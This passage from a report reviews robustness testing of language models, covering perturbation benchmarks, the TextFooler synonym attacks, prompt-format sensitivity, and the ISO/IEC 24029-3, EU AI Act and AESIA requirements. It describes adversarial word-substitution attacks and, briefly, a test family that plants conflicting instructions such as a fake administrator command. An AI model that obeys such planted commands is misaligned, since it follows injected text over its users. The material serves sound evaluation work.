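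| Word | Synonym | The kettle I purchased on 3 May has not arrived. |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | I am still waiting for the kettle I ordered on 3 May. |
| Sentence | Added irrelevant text | The kettle I ordered on 3 May has not arrived. My sister owns a red one. |
| Format | Template | COMPLAINT: The kettle I ordered on 3 May has not arrived. RECEIVED? |
| Format | Order of answer options | "(A) yes (B) no" becomes "(A) no (B) yes" |

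Format perturbations change what surrounds a sentence but not the sentence itself. For example, if a question has two answer options and the correct one is B, reversing their order makes it A, so the tester has to update the label.

People understand all of these versions in the same way, but a language model reads text as tokens, short strings that often match whole common words. A misspelling such as "kettel" breaks into rarer tokens. Tran (2026) describes the 68 text perturbations in the software library *perturber* as sharing this mechanism, in which an edit that a reader hardly notices changes the sequence of tokens the model receives.

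Typing errors also depend on the keyboard. *MulTypo*, the error generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), uses each language's keyboard layout to imitate human typing errors.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, robustness to typing errors, or negation, and whose columns are three kinds of test.

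A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test perturbs an input in a way that should not change the output, for example by replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test perturbs an input so that the output should move in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the system rate it as more positive.

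Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same system, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. A system that calls every tweet neutral passes an invariance test, which checks only whether predictions stay the same, but it fails the minimum functionality tests.

A tester can produce many test sentences by writing a template with gaps, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap. Three negations, four verbs and ten things give 120 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones.

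Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to the commercial sentiment systems of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. The table gives the share of test cases that each system failed.

| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
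| Replace a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace a person's name | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Negate a positive opinion, with neutral words between | Functionality | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

Google and Amazon perform similarly on typing errors. Amazon does worse than Google when a web address is added to a tweet, and Google does worse when a name is changed, so which of the two looks more robust would depend on the choice of perturbations. All three systems fail almost completely on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

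Models with high benchmark accuracy still had such failures. BERT, a research model with 92.7% accuracy on a standard sentiment test, failed on 74% of the sentences in the last row. A second BERT model, which judges whether two questions mean the same thing, had 91.1% accuracy on a standard test. When Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions with simple rewordings, for example by adding "Do you think" at the start, it failed on 69% of the pairs.

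These rates describe the test sentences, and nobody knows how often real customers write sentences like them. The method is therefore better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often they occur in use. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment system found new bugs with CheckList even after extensive testing. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

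### Measuring how much a text has changed

CheckList has no severity levels. For Gaussian noise, a tester can raise one number and expect the picture to get steadily worse, but text has no such number. Consider this invented complaint of 40 words:

> The kettle I ordered on 3 May has not arrived. The driver was polite on the phone and promised to call on Friday. I have already paid the full price, so please write to me this week about the order.

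The simplest measure of severity is the share of words changed. A 5% change, which appears in a Spanish guide to the EU AI Act, alters two words in a 40-word text.

Another measure is edit distance, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses a relative of it:

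$$\text{score}=1-\frac{2M}{T}$$

Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts, so identical texts score 0. The table shows both measures for three alterations of the complaint.

| Alteration | Words replaced | Score | Has the kettle arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "polite" to "courteous", "price" to "amount" | 5% | 0.05 | No, as before |
| "not" to "now", "phone" to "phome" | 5% | 0.01 | Yes |
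| Last sentence moved to the beginning | 0% | 0.43 | No, as before |

Only the second alteration changes the answer, but it has the lowest edit distance, at 2, compared with 12 for the harmless synonyms.

A program that changes two words at random in a 40-word complaint will pick "not" 5% of the time. If every complaint in a test set has one such word, and changing it reverses the complaint's meaning, 5% of the expected answers become wrong. A system that reads every altered complaint correctly would then score 95%, and the missing five points would look like a lack of robustness.

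Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the tester compares the directions of the two lists. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. Opposites can get similar embeddings because the networks learn from the contexts in which words appear, and words such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences. Many synonym attacks use embeddings designed to keep opposites apart.

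Human ratings are the most direct measure, but they depend on the question asked. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meanings differ. The researchers instead ask raters how strongly they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and require an average of at least 4.

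Tran used a language model as a judge to compare 313 pairs of texts. The rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57 for embedding similarity and −0.37 for edit distance. Tran concludes that embedding similarity only duplicates the judge's verdicts, so edit distance is more useful alongside them. But a correlation of 0.57 still allows substantial disagreement between embedding similarity and the judge, and Tran reports no human ratings that could show which was right.

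The definition of validity matters as much as the measure. Tran's judge found the same meaning in every pair with altered formatting but in only 74% of pairs with word-level changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models under 15 text perturbations, also used a model as judge, on the four word-level perturbations most likely to cause trouble, and found only 5 invalid cases in 2,400. Tran's judge compared meanings, whereas *Brittlebench*'s checked whether the original answer was still correct and the question still answerable. A garbled chemistry question can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer. The 5 invalid cases came from changes to small words and symbols, such as a split that broke up "greater than".

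### Attack success when the meaning has to survive

Some testers search for word changes that cause errors instead of drawing changes at random. TextFooler, a well-known example, replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. It succeeded on 85 to 95% of texts in five datasets.

Morris and colleagues asked judges whether the altered texts kept their original meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of a similar program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would agree with the new label. A grammar checker also found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than their originals.

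They then built a stricter version of TextFooler that accepts a substitute only if its embedding similarity to the original word is at least 0.9 (TextFooler's minimum was 0.5) and the original and altered sentences have a similarity of at least 0.98. It also rejects any text with new grammatical errors.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, strict | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict |
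|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The minimum similarity between words made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate on the single sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

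Some of the successes lost in the fall of more than 70 points may have been valid, because strict cutoffs also forbid some good synonyms and the 3.28 rating is an average over sound and unsound texts. The rate of valid successes for such attacks probably lies between the two columns. Finding it would require rating every successful text separately.

Even the strict version changed 11% of the words in the single sentences it altered, yet their meaning rating was above 4. Changing 5% of the words can reverse the meaning of a complaint, so the share of words changed is a poor guide to whether a text is still valid.

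Validity rules also explain TextFooler's apparent lead over GeneticAttack. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate, but its rules were looser. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both search methods, GeneticAttack's found slightly more failures, 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules, but it used about 160 times as many queries.

### Prompt format

A language model's prompt combines instructions, any worked examples and the question, and each part can be perturbed. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made 4,788 adversarial prompts for eight tasks, with changes to characters, words, sentences and meaning that imitate plausible user errors. They concluded that the language models of the time were not robust to these prompts.

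*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied the format of prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and the separators between parts, without changing the wording. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples, and after training to follow instructions.

The 76-point gap is the largest in that study and comes from a model that is now old. The study also found that the formats that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another, so any leaderboard with a single fixed format favours some models by accident. FormatSpread, the study's remedy, samples plausible formats and reports the range of accuracies instead of one number.

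### Rankings under different families

Brittlebench tests more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025. Its 15 perturbations fall into four groups: word-level changes, padding at both ends of the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. Romanou and colleagues applied them to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of six of their eight models, prompted without worked examples.

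| Model | Unaltered | Typing errors | Random extra spaces | Quotation marks at both ends | Paraphrased sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 68.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 69.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
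| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 65.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first under typing errors and fourth under extra spaces. Adding quotation marks barely changes GPT-5's score, but its rank rises from fifth to third, while Qwen3-8B loses 16.5 points and drops from third to fifth. Paraphrasing lowers most of the models' scores by about a point or less, but lowers GPT-5's by nearly six.

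Across the six open-weight models in the study, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases, including swaps between two nearly equal models. Some perturbations changed the ranking more than others, as measured by rank correlation. With no worked examples, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines.

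Each of these perturbations is applied at a single severity level, and some are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typing error, so about 20 of the 40 words in the kettle complaint would contain one. Few customers make that many errors. When Romanou and colleagues tested two large models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typing errors increased. It changed irregularly with the number of padding characters, as it did for some image perturbations in *VLM-RobustBench*.

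The study's summary figures also depend on group size. Each group's figure is the drop under its most harmful perturbation, and the word-level group has more chances of a large drop because it has six perturbations and the others have three. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level drop is 6.5 points and the average over the six is 3.2. The headline figure, a loss of about 21%, comes from the weakest model, Llama 3.1-8B, under the quotation-mark perturbation.

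Some of the measured losses may also come from answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. Romanou and colleagues excluded these answers in a separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning. In that analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.0% on unaltered questions without reasoning, compared with 78.6% in the main results. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from unreadable answers, because the analysis also pools all questions instead of averaging over benchmarks. Reasoning reduced the loss from perturbation only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

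On programming problems, a word-level change can alter the task itself. Models copied split words from the prompt into their code, and the code then did not run. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The validity check covered only the multiple-choice questions.

Golsefid graded perturbations more carefully. A language model rewrote 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of strength, and a program recorded the level each rewrite actually reached, which was not always the level requested. Automatic checks, mainly that the numbers, meaning and answer were preserved, then rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates. Cutoffs differ between families, so levels are comparable only within a family.

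The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered problems and, for each perturbation family, its accuracy weighted toward the problems that changed most.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing and word noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Format | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
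| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Extra text on the same topic | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o-mini is far ahead of Phi-4-mini under noise and behind it when the problem contains extra text. Golsefid writes that the weighting preserves the original order of the models, but that is not true in these rows.

Every model did worse with conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. This family is a borderline perturbation because the test counts the original answer as correct. That assumes a model should ignore an order placed after the problem, but in some applications, obeying would be preferable.

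*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) instead concludes that the types of perturbation are largely equivalent sources of noise. It found that details such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect, and it cites a benchmark of questions about tables in which no type was consistently the hardest. The conclusion may hold for mild layout changes and for averages over many models, but it does not fit Llama 3.1-8B in Brittlebench, which lost 21.6 points under the quotation-mark perturbation and gained 1.8 to 3.2 points from paraphrases.

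Newer models seem less affected by rewording. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, poses each problem in a standard template and in a natural rewording, and measures the share of problems that a model solves in both versions. For GPT-5.1 and two other models, this share was clearly lower than their accuracy on either version. For GPT-5.5 it was only 0.76% below its accuracy on the templates. Model size alone is a weaker predictor, since typing errors hurt small and large models alike among the 18 that *MulTypo* tested.

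### Separating perturbation effects from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure the effect of rewording a prompt, the tester first needs to know how often the answers change when the wording stays the same.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times with the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely next token, and only 0.7 to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed between right and wrong. They also ran four rewordings of each prompt, five times each. Average accuracy hardly changed, staying between 80 and 82% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

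A stable average can hide many changed answers that cancel out. Chen and colleagues report the standard deviation of the difference between paired results. When each result is either right or wrong and the two averages are nearly equal, the square of this standard deviation is approximately the share of pairs that differ. The table uses that share to compare the changes between two identical runs with the changes between two wordings.

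| Model | Results that differ between identical runs | Results that differ between two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | About 0.1% | 0.9–3.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | About 1.0% | 0.3–1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 1.2% | 2.7–4.4% |

Rewording the prompt clearly changes the answers of the first and third models, but it changes Llama 3.3-70B's answers about as often as rerunning the same prompt does. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewording has a larger effect than rerunning on all three models. However, they compare the spread of single results across wordings with the spread of average scores across identical runs, and single results vary more than averages.

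Tran gives a similar warning about averages. Swapping easily confused words barely changed any tested model's accuracy on a science quiz, but it changed around fifty answers per model.

To find out whether a particular change matters, such as a patient's gender in a medical question, a tester needs to compare its effect with that of other rewordings, not only with repeated runs. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The model was about as sensitive to paraphrasing as to the change of gender, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias.

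A paraphrase used for comparison has to change as much of the text as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B decide whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of its decisions, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. The team therefore matches each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens. Within one family, the share of tokens changed can thus serve as a rough severity scale, as long as the meaning stays the same.

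They applied this control to an earlier medical study with two Llama models. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it was no larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. The method can still detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient is male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. However, a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning would raise the threshold for detecting an effect, and with only 100 patient descriptions, the study could have missed small effects.

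Romanou and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a formula. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the perturbation. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when rewording a question changes whether the answer is right. Their brittleness score, the second term divided by the total, is about a half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so chance variation between runs counts as brittleness, and they call the second term an upper bound.

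Brittleness is a proportion, so an accurate model can still score badly. A model that answers every question correctly in 95% of wordings has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is harder for it than another. Brittleness is 0% for a model that gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording.

Choosing a single wording also adds an error that more questions cannot remove, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows by simulation. Suppose a model's accuracy is about 80% and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error from the choice of questions is about 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and 0.4 with 10,000, but the error from the wording stays at 2 points. Averaging over ten randomly chosen wordings would cut it to about 0.6.

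## What ISO/IEC 24029-3 and the EU AI Act ask of perturbation tests

Researchers choose the perturbations, severity levels and averages in their own benchmarks. But a company that sells AI for hiring, medical diagnosis or policing in the European Union will soon have to show that its system is robust, and whoever checks the evidence will have to judge whether the company tested enough. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series and the EU's AI Act, with the European standards that will support it, are both relevant to that judgement.

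The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, statistical methods measure how far performance falls below an unperturbed reference, formal methods give mathematical proofs, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods, which include most tests on corrupted images and altered text.

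ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a draft, and its final wording may differ. ISO (2025) circulated the text in December 2025. National standards bodies could vote on it until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026). In June 2026 ISO listed the draft at stage 40.60, which means that the vote had closed.

### Requirements and recommendations in the draft

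In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A tester who ignores a "should" can still claim to follow the standard. The table sorts the points that affect perturbation tests.

| Stage or topic | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set robustness objectives, metrics and thresholds, and justify the thresholds | Describe the type, variability and intensity of the expected challenges, with a justification |
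| Testing before release | Test each perturbation separately where possible, and also test "meaningful combinations" | Keep the test data independent of the training data |
| Test data | Document and justify the data and every tool that selects, generates or transforms it | Make the two inputs of a pair differ only in the perturbation |
| Deployment | Include the effect of each changed calculation in any check, where applicable | Check that new hardware or software does not push the network past its thresholds |
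| Use | Repeat the test regularly on new data, with the same thresholds | |

The tester must set the threshold before the assessment, so nobody can choose it after seeing the score. If a team has no threshold at the planning stage, it must set one during development, based on the system's baseline performance.

An organisation must also define the range of inputs the system is meant for, called its intended domain, and state whether a test covers unusual conditions inside that domain or inputs outside it. ISO's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. A poor microphone or distant background voices are inside its domain, and Austrian German is outside. A weak result on Austrian German doesn't mean the system fails at its purpose, but a buyer in Austria would need to know about it.

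The draft recommends but doesn't require that a test plan state the intensity, or severity, of a perturbation, so a tester who plans to test "fog" without saying how thick breaks no explicit rule. The tester must later document the tools and algorithms that made the foggy images, but the draft doesn't mention parameter values, library versions or random seeds. Those details can decide the result, as the comparison of ImageNet-C's released files with noise added in memory showed.

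The deployment advice concerns the technology stack, the software and hardware on which a network runs. Companies often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it onto a phone or camera, and ISO recommends checking that the smaller version still meets the thresholds. This check could reasonably be a requirement, since the software changes in *SysNoise* lowered accuracy even on undamaged photographs. The advice covers only the network's own software, not changes to the program that creates the perturbed inputs.

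### How a system passes

The simplest method in the draft compares performance on normal data with performance on perturbed data. If accuracy is the measure, the system counts as robust when

$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}<\tau$$

where τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10 points. Network A falls from 90% to 78% under blur and fails, while network B falls from 70% to 62% and passes, although A still recognises far more blurred images than B. A tester can avoid this by adding a minimum for the perturbed accuracy itself, which the draft neither requires nor rules out.

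For a specific, well-understood change, the tester can count failed test cases instead. ISO gives CheckList's letter-swapping test as an example. The system passes if the failure rate is below the threshold. This tests prediction consistency, which the draft calls stability.

Testers can also estimate the probability that some perturbation in a set range breaks the required behaviour, using sampling methods designed to find rare failures. ISO notes that these methods can find counterexamples but give no guarantee. For attacks, the draft uses the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and lists gradient methods as a way to find harmful changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search over rotations can make a fragile network look robust.

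The draft is less convincing on uncertainty, where it suggests that lower entropy across a network's predictions means higher robustness. Entropy is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a useless classifier that answers "van" with complete certainty for every picture has an entropy of zero. ISO recommends using the results of two other methods, which use the separation between classes and the curvature of the network's output, only to compare networks and not as an absolute measure of robustness.

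### Choices the draft leaves open

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 gives examples of perturbations, such as lighting and weather for images, accents and background noise for speech, and power-line noise for heart recordings. It does not include a list of perturbation families, a severity scale or a minimum number of test inputs. ISO's reason is that the relevant circumstances depend largely on the use case, so nobody can list every way to specify them.

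As a result, two testers can follow the draft and reach opposite verdicts on the same network. Suppose both test the classifier from the brightness example, which scored 82% on unaltered images, and both set a threshold of 10 points for the average drop in accuracy before they start. The first argues that the camera will never face brightening beyond level 3, tests three levels, and passes the network because it averages 78%, a drop of 4 points. The second expects low sun, tests all five levels, and fails the network because it averages 71%, a drop of 11 points. Both have documented their justifications. To decide which is right, an auditor would need evidence about the camera's surroundings, which the draft doesn't specify.

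The phrase "meaningful combinations" is similarly open to interpretation. Eight perturbations have 28 pairs and 56 triples, and a tester could pick one harmless pair and call it the meaningful one. A covering array would be a more systematic way to choose combinations.

The draft doesn't specify a sample size, and that omission has nothing to do with the use case. The draft compares the measured failure rate with the threshold and leaves no margin for chance. Suppose a system's true failure rate under typing errors is 6% and the threshold is 5%, so it should fail. On a test of 100 inputs, it would still show fewer than five failures, and pass, about 28% of the time. On 1,000 inputs it would pass about 8% of the time, and on 10,000 almost never. The draft also has no rule about repeated attempts, so a company that tested this system on five fresh samples of 100, without improving it, would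 have an 80% chance of passing at least once.

A standard could close this gap by requiring enough inputs for 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the threshold. With a 5% threshold and no failures, 59 independent inputs are enough, and each failure raises the number needed.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to a system's risk. High-risk systems include many used in healthcare, education, employment, access to services and law enforcement. Providers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

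The first paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The second tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, rather than specifying them. The fourth requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The fifth requires protection against people who try to manipulate the system, including with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

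Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold, prescribes no test, and does not mention noise, blur or typing errors. Such accidental changes presumably fall under paragraph 4, although fog is not obviously an "error" or a "fault". Recital 75 is more helpful because it adds unexpected situations to the list. Changes that an attacker chooses fall under paragraph 5. This distinction resembles the one between average-case and worst-case tests, so a company may need both. ISO's draft treats adversarial robustness as part of ordinary robustness, so a report that follows the draft would have to split its results to match the Act.

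The fourth paragraph also allows companies to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which changes what a perturbation test should count. For example, if a car-park barrier recognises vans and calls an attendant when fog is too thick, an accuracy test would score every call as a failure. A test of the fail-safe should instead check whether the system detects the fog in time. ISO's draft allows testers to assess the trigger for such a handover instead of the network's answers.

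The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, wrote that these duties would apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

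### The European standard on robustness

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the matching legal requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the areas for which the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards.

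The plan for that work has changed several times. The committee first intended to write a single "AI trustworthiness framework" that would answer five of the Commission's requests, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. By early 2026 the framework had two parts, and the second, the draft European standard prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness. The working group dealt with comments on that draft in January, and ETUC reported in February that the draft was about to go to the Commission, ahead of a public enquiry.

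The committee then divided the framework again. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and no part on accuracy or robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that accuracy is now Part 4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's project register, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for Part 5, on robustness, and lists no draft.

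| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Latest listed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft due in January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft dated September 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Separate project |
| 5 | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

Since the renumbering, prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, but the Spanish guide discussed below names it as the future basis for assessing robustness. DIN still lists the January 2027 draft under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency.

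In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the standards that support the Act. The robustness standard will miss that target because it still needs a draft and a public enquiry. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is a rough guide to how long the enquiry and later steps take. Its enquiry was due to start within weeks of the October announcement, and the standard failed to win approval in January 2026 after 1,288 comments. The finished version was on Luxembourg's list by July, about nine months after the planned start of the enquiry. If an enquiry on robustness began in March 2027 and the process took as long, the standard would appear in December 2027, when the first duties take effect.

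CEN and CENELEC also agreed to skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive and to keep the comments for the next version. An objection that the robustness requirements are too vague could then go unaddressed until after the first version is in force.

### The Spanish test for a system that flags false reports

Until the standards arrive, companies have to rely on guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers a worked example in its robustness guide, which is not legally binding and was developed with participants in a pilot scheme for testing high-risk systems.

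The example is a system that sorts reports, or complaints, into true and false. The risk analysis requires that small variations in the text leave the answer the same, and that single data items or keywords do not trigger a category. The most serious mistake is to label a true complaint as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The test has four steps:

1. Select the same number of true and false reports from the verification data.
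2. Take a broad, general list of Spanish words.
3. Use the list to make new versions of each report, with random changes to 5% of the words.
4. Study how the system's response to the new versions differs from its response to the originals.

The example doesn't give the number of reports, the number of versions of each, or the share of changed answers that would count as a failure.

The test can't measure accuracy on the altered reports, only consistency. Whether a report is true depends on what happened, not on its wording. If the program changes "bag" to "lamp", nobody can say whether the new report is true, because nobody made it. The tester can only check whether the system's answer stayed the same, so a system that calls every report true would pass.

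Within that limit, the test would catch a system that is fragile in general. If random changes flip 30% of its answers, a few dozen altered reports are enough to reveal the problem. The test is much weaker against the danger identified in the risk analysis. Suppose the system calls a report false whenever it contains the word "insurance". The program changes ten words in a 200-word report, so if "insurance" appears once, each altered version has a 5% chance of losing it. With one version per report, the test would usually miss the problem in any given report. It would take 59 versions of a report to have a 95% chance of removing the word at least once.

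Adding the keyword is even less likely. If the list has 10,000 words, the chance that one of the ten replacements is "insurance" is about 0.1%. A tester would need about 3,000 versions of one report for a 95% chance of seeing a true complaint turn "false" because of that word. It takes far less work to add a neutral sentence with the suspect word, such as "I have home insurance", to each true report and count the changed answers. To find suspect words, the tester can compare how often each word appears in true and false reports.

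The random words also produce text that nobody would write. "The man took my lamp outside the station" is odd but readable, while "the man took my although outside the station" is ungrammatical. A changed answer on such a sentence is weak evidence about how the system handles real complaints. The test contains none of the variation found in real complaints, which includes typing errors, regional vocabulary, translated statements and the habits of the officer who writes the report down. It also has a single severity level, so it cannot show whether the system starts to fail at 1% or only at 5%.

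An overall rate could hide the error that matters most. In a hypothetical test with 500 true and 500 false reports, 9% of the true reports and 1% of the false ones change category. The overall rate is 5%, but people who filed true reports bear almost all of the harm. Using equal numbers of each, as AESIA recommends, makes it easy to report the two rates separately, although the steps don't include this.

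AESIA adds a second check, which it calls a formal method. The tester picks a control group of true and false reports and counts how often words related to each category appear in each one. From these counts, the tester builds a function that gives the correct answer for every report in the control group, then compares the system's answers with the function's, both inside and outside the group.

This check may work against the purpose of the first. The function decides by word counts, so a system that relied on keywords would agree closely with it, while a system that understood the text could disagree. Word counts also ignore order. "My cousin took the phone, not the stranger" and "The stranger took the phone, not my cousin" contain the same words but identify different people as the thief. A function that fits a small control group perfectly may also have learned patterns that occur there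 only by chance, so its answers on other reports are a doubtful standard.

AESIA's guide is stricter about software than ISO's draft. AESIA says that the validation and production environments must be identical, or be made so by mechanisms such as software containers, and that testers must validate robustness on hardware that replicates the final computing capacity. The guide's second example, an employee promotion system, covers another kind of perturbation, missing data. Its risk analysis assumes that information could be missing for any employee. The system flags people with less information than average and offers a second ranking based on estimates of the missing data. To test this, a company could delete fields from complete records at random and measure how far each person moves in the ranking.

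Under AESIA's general procedure, companies should repeat testing and correction until they reach their robustness target. This is sensible if each round ends with a test on new data. Otherwise, developers gradually fit the system to the test, as researchers did with ImageNet-C.

### Other assessment catalogues

Companies can also use the AI assessment catalogue that Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published in 2021, before the European standards. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability (which includes robustness), security and privacy. For each topic, the developer estimates how much harm a failure could do, sets measurable targets and documents the steps taken to meet them. The catalogue suits a company that has to justify a whole system, not only its behaviour under perturbation.

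DIN SPEC 92001-2, which the German standards institute published in 2020, deals only with robustness. It separates adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for images. A tester who follows it is therefore less likely to present a good score on random noise as evidence of safety from attack.

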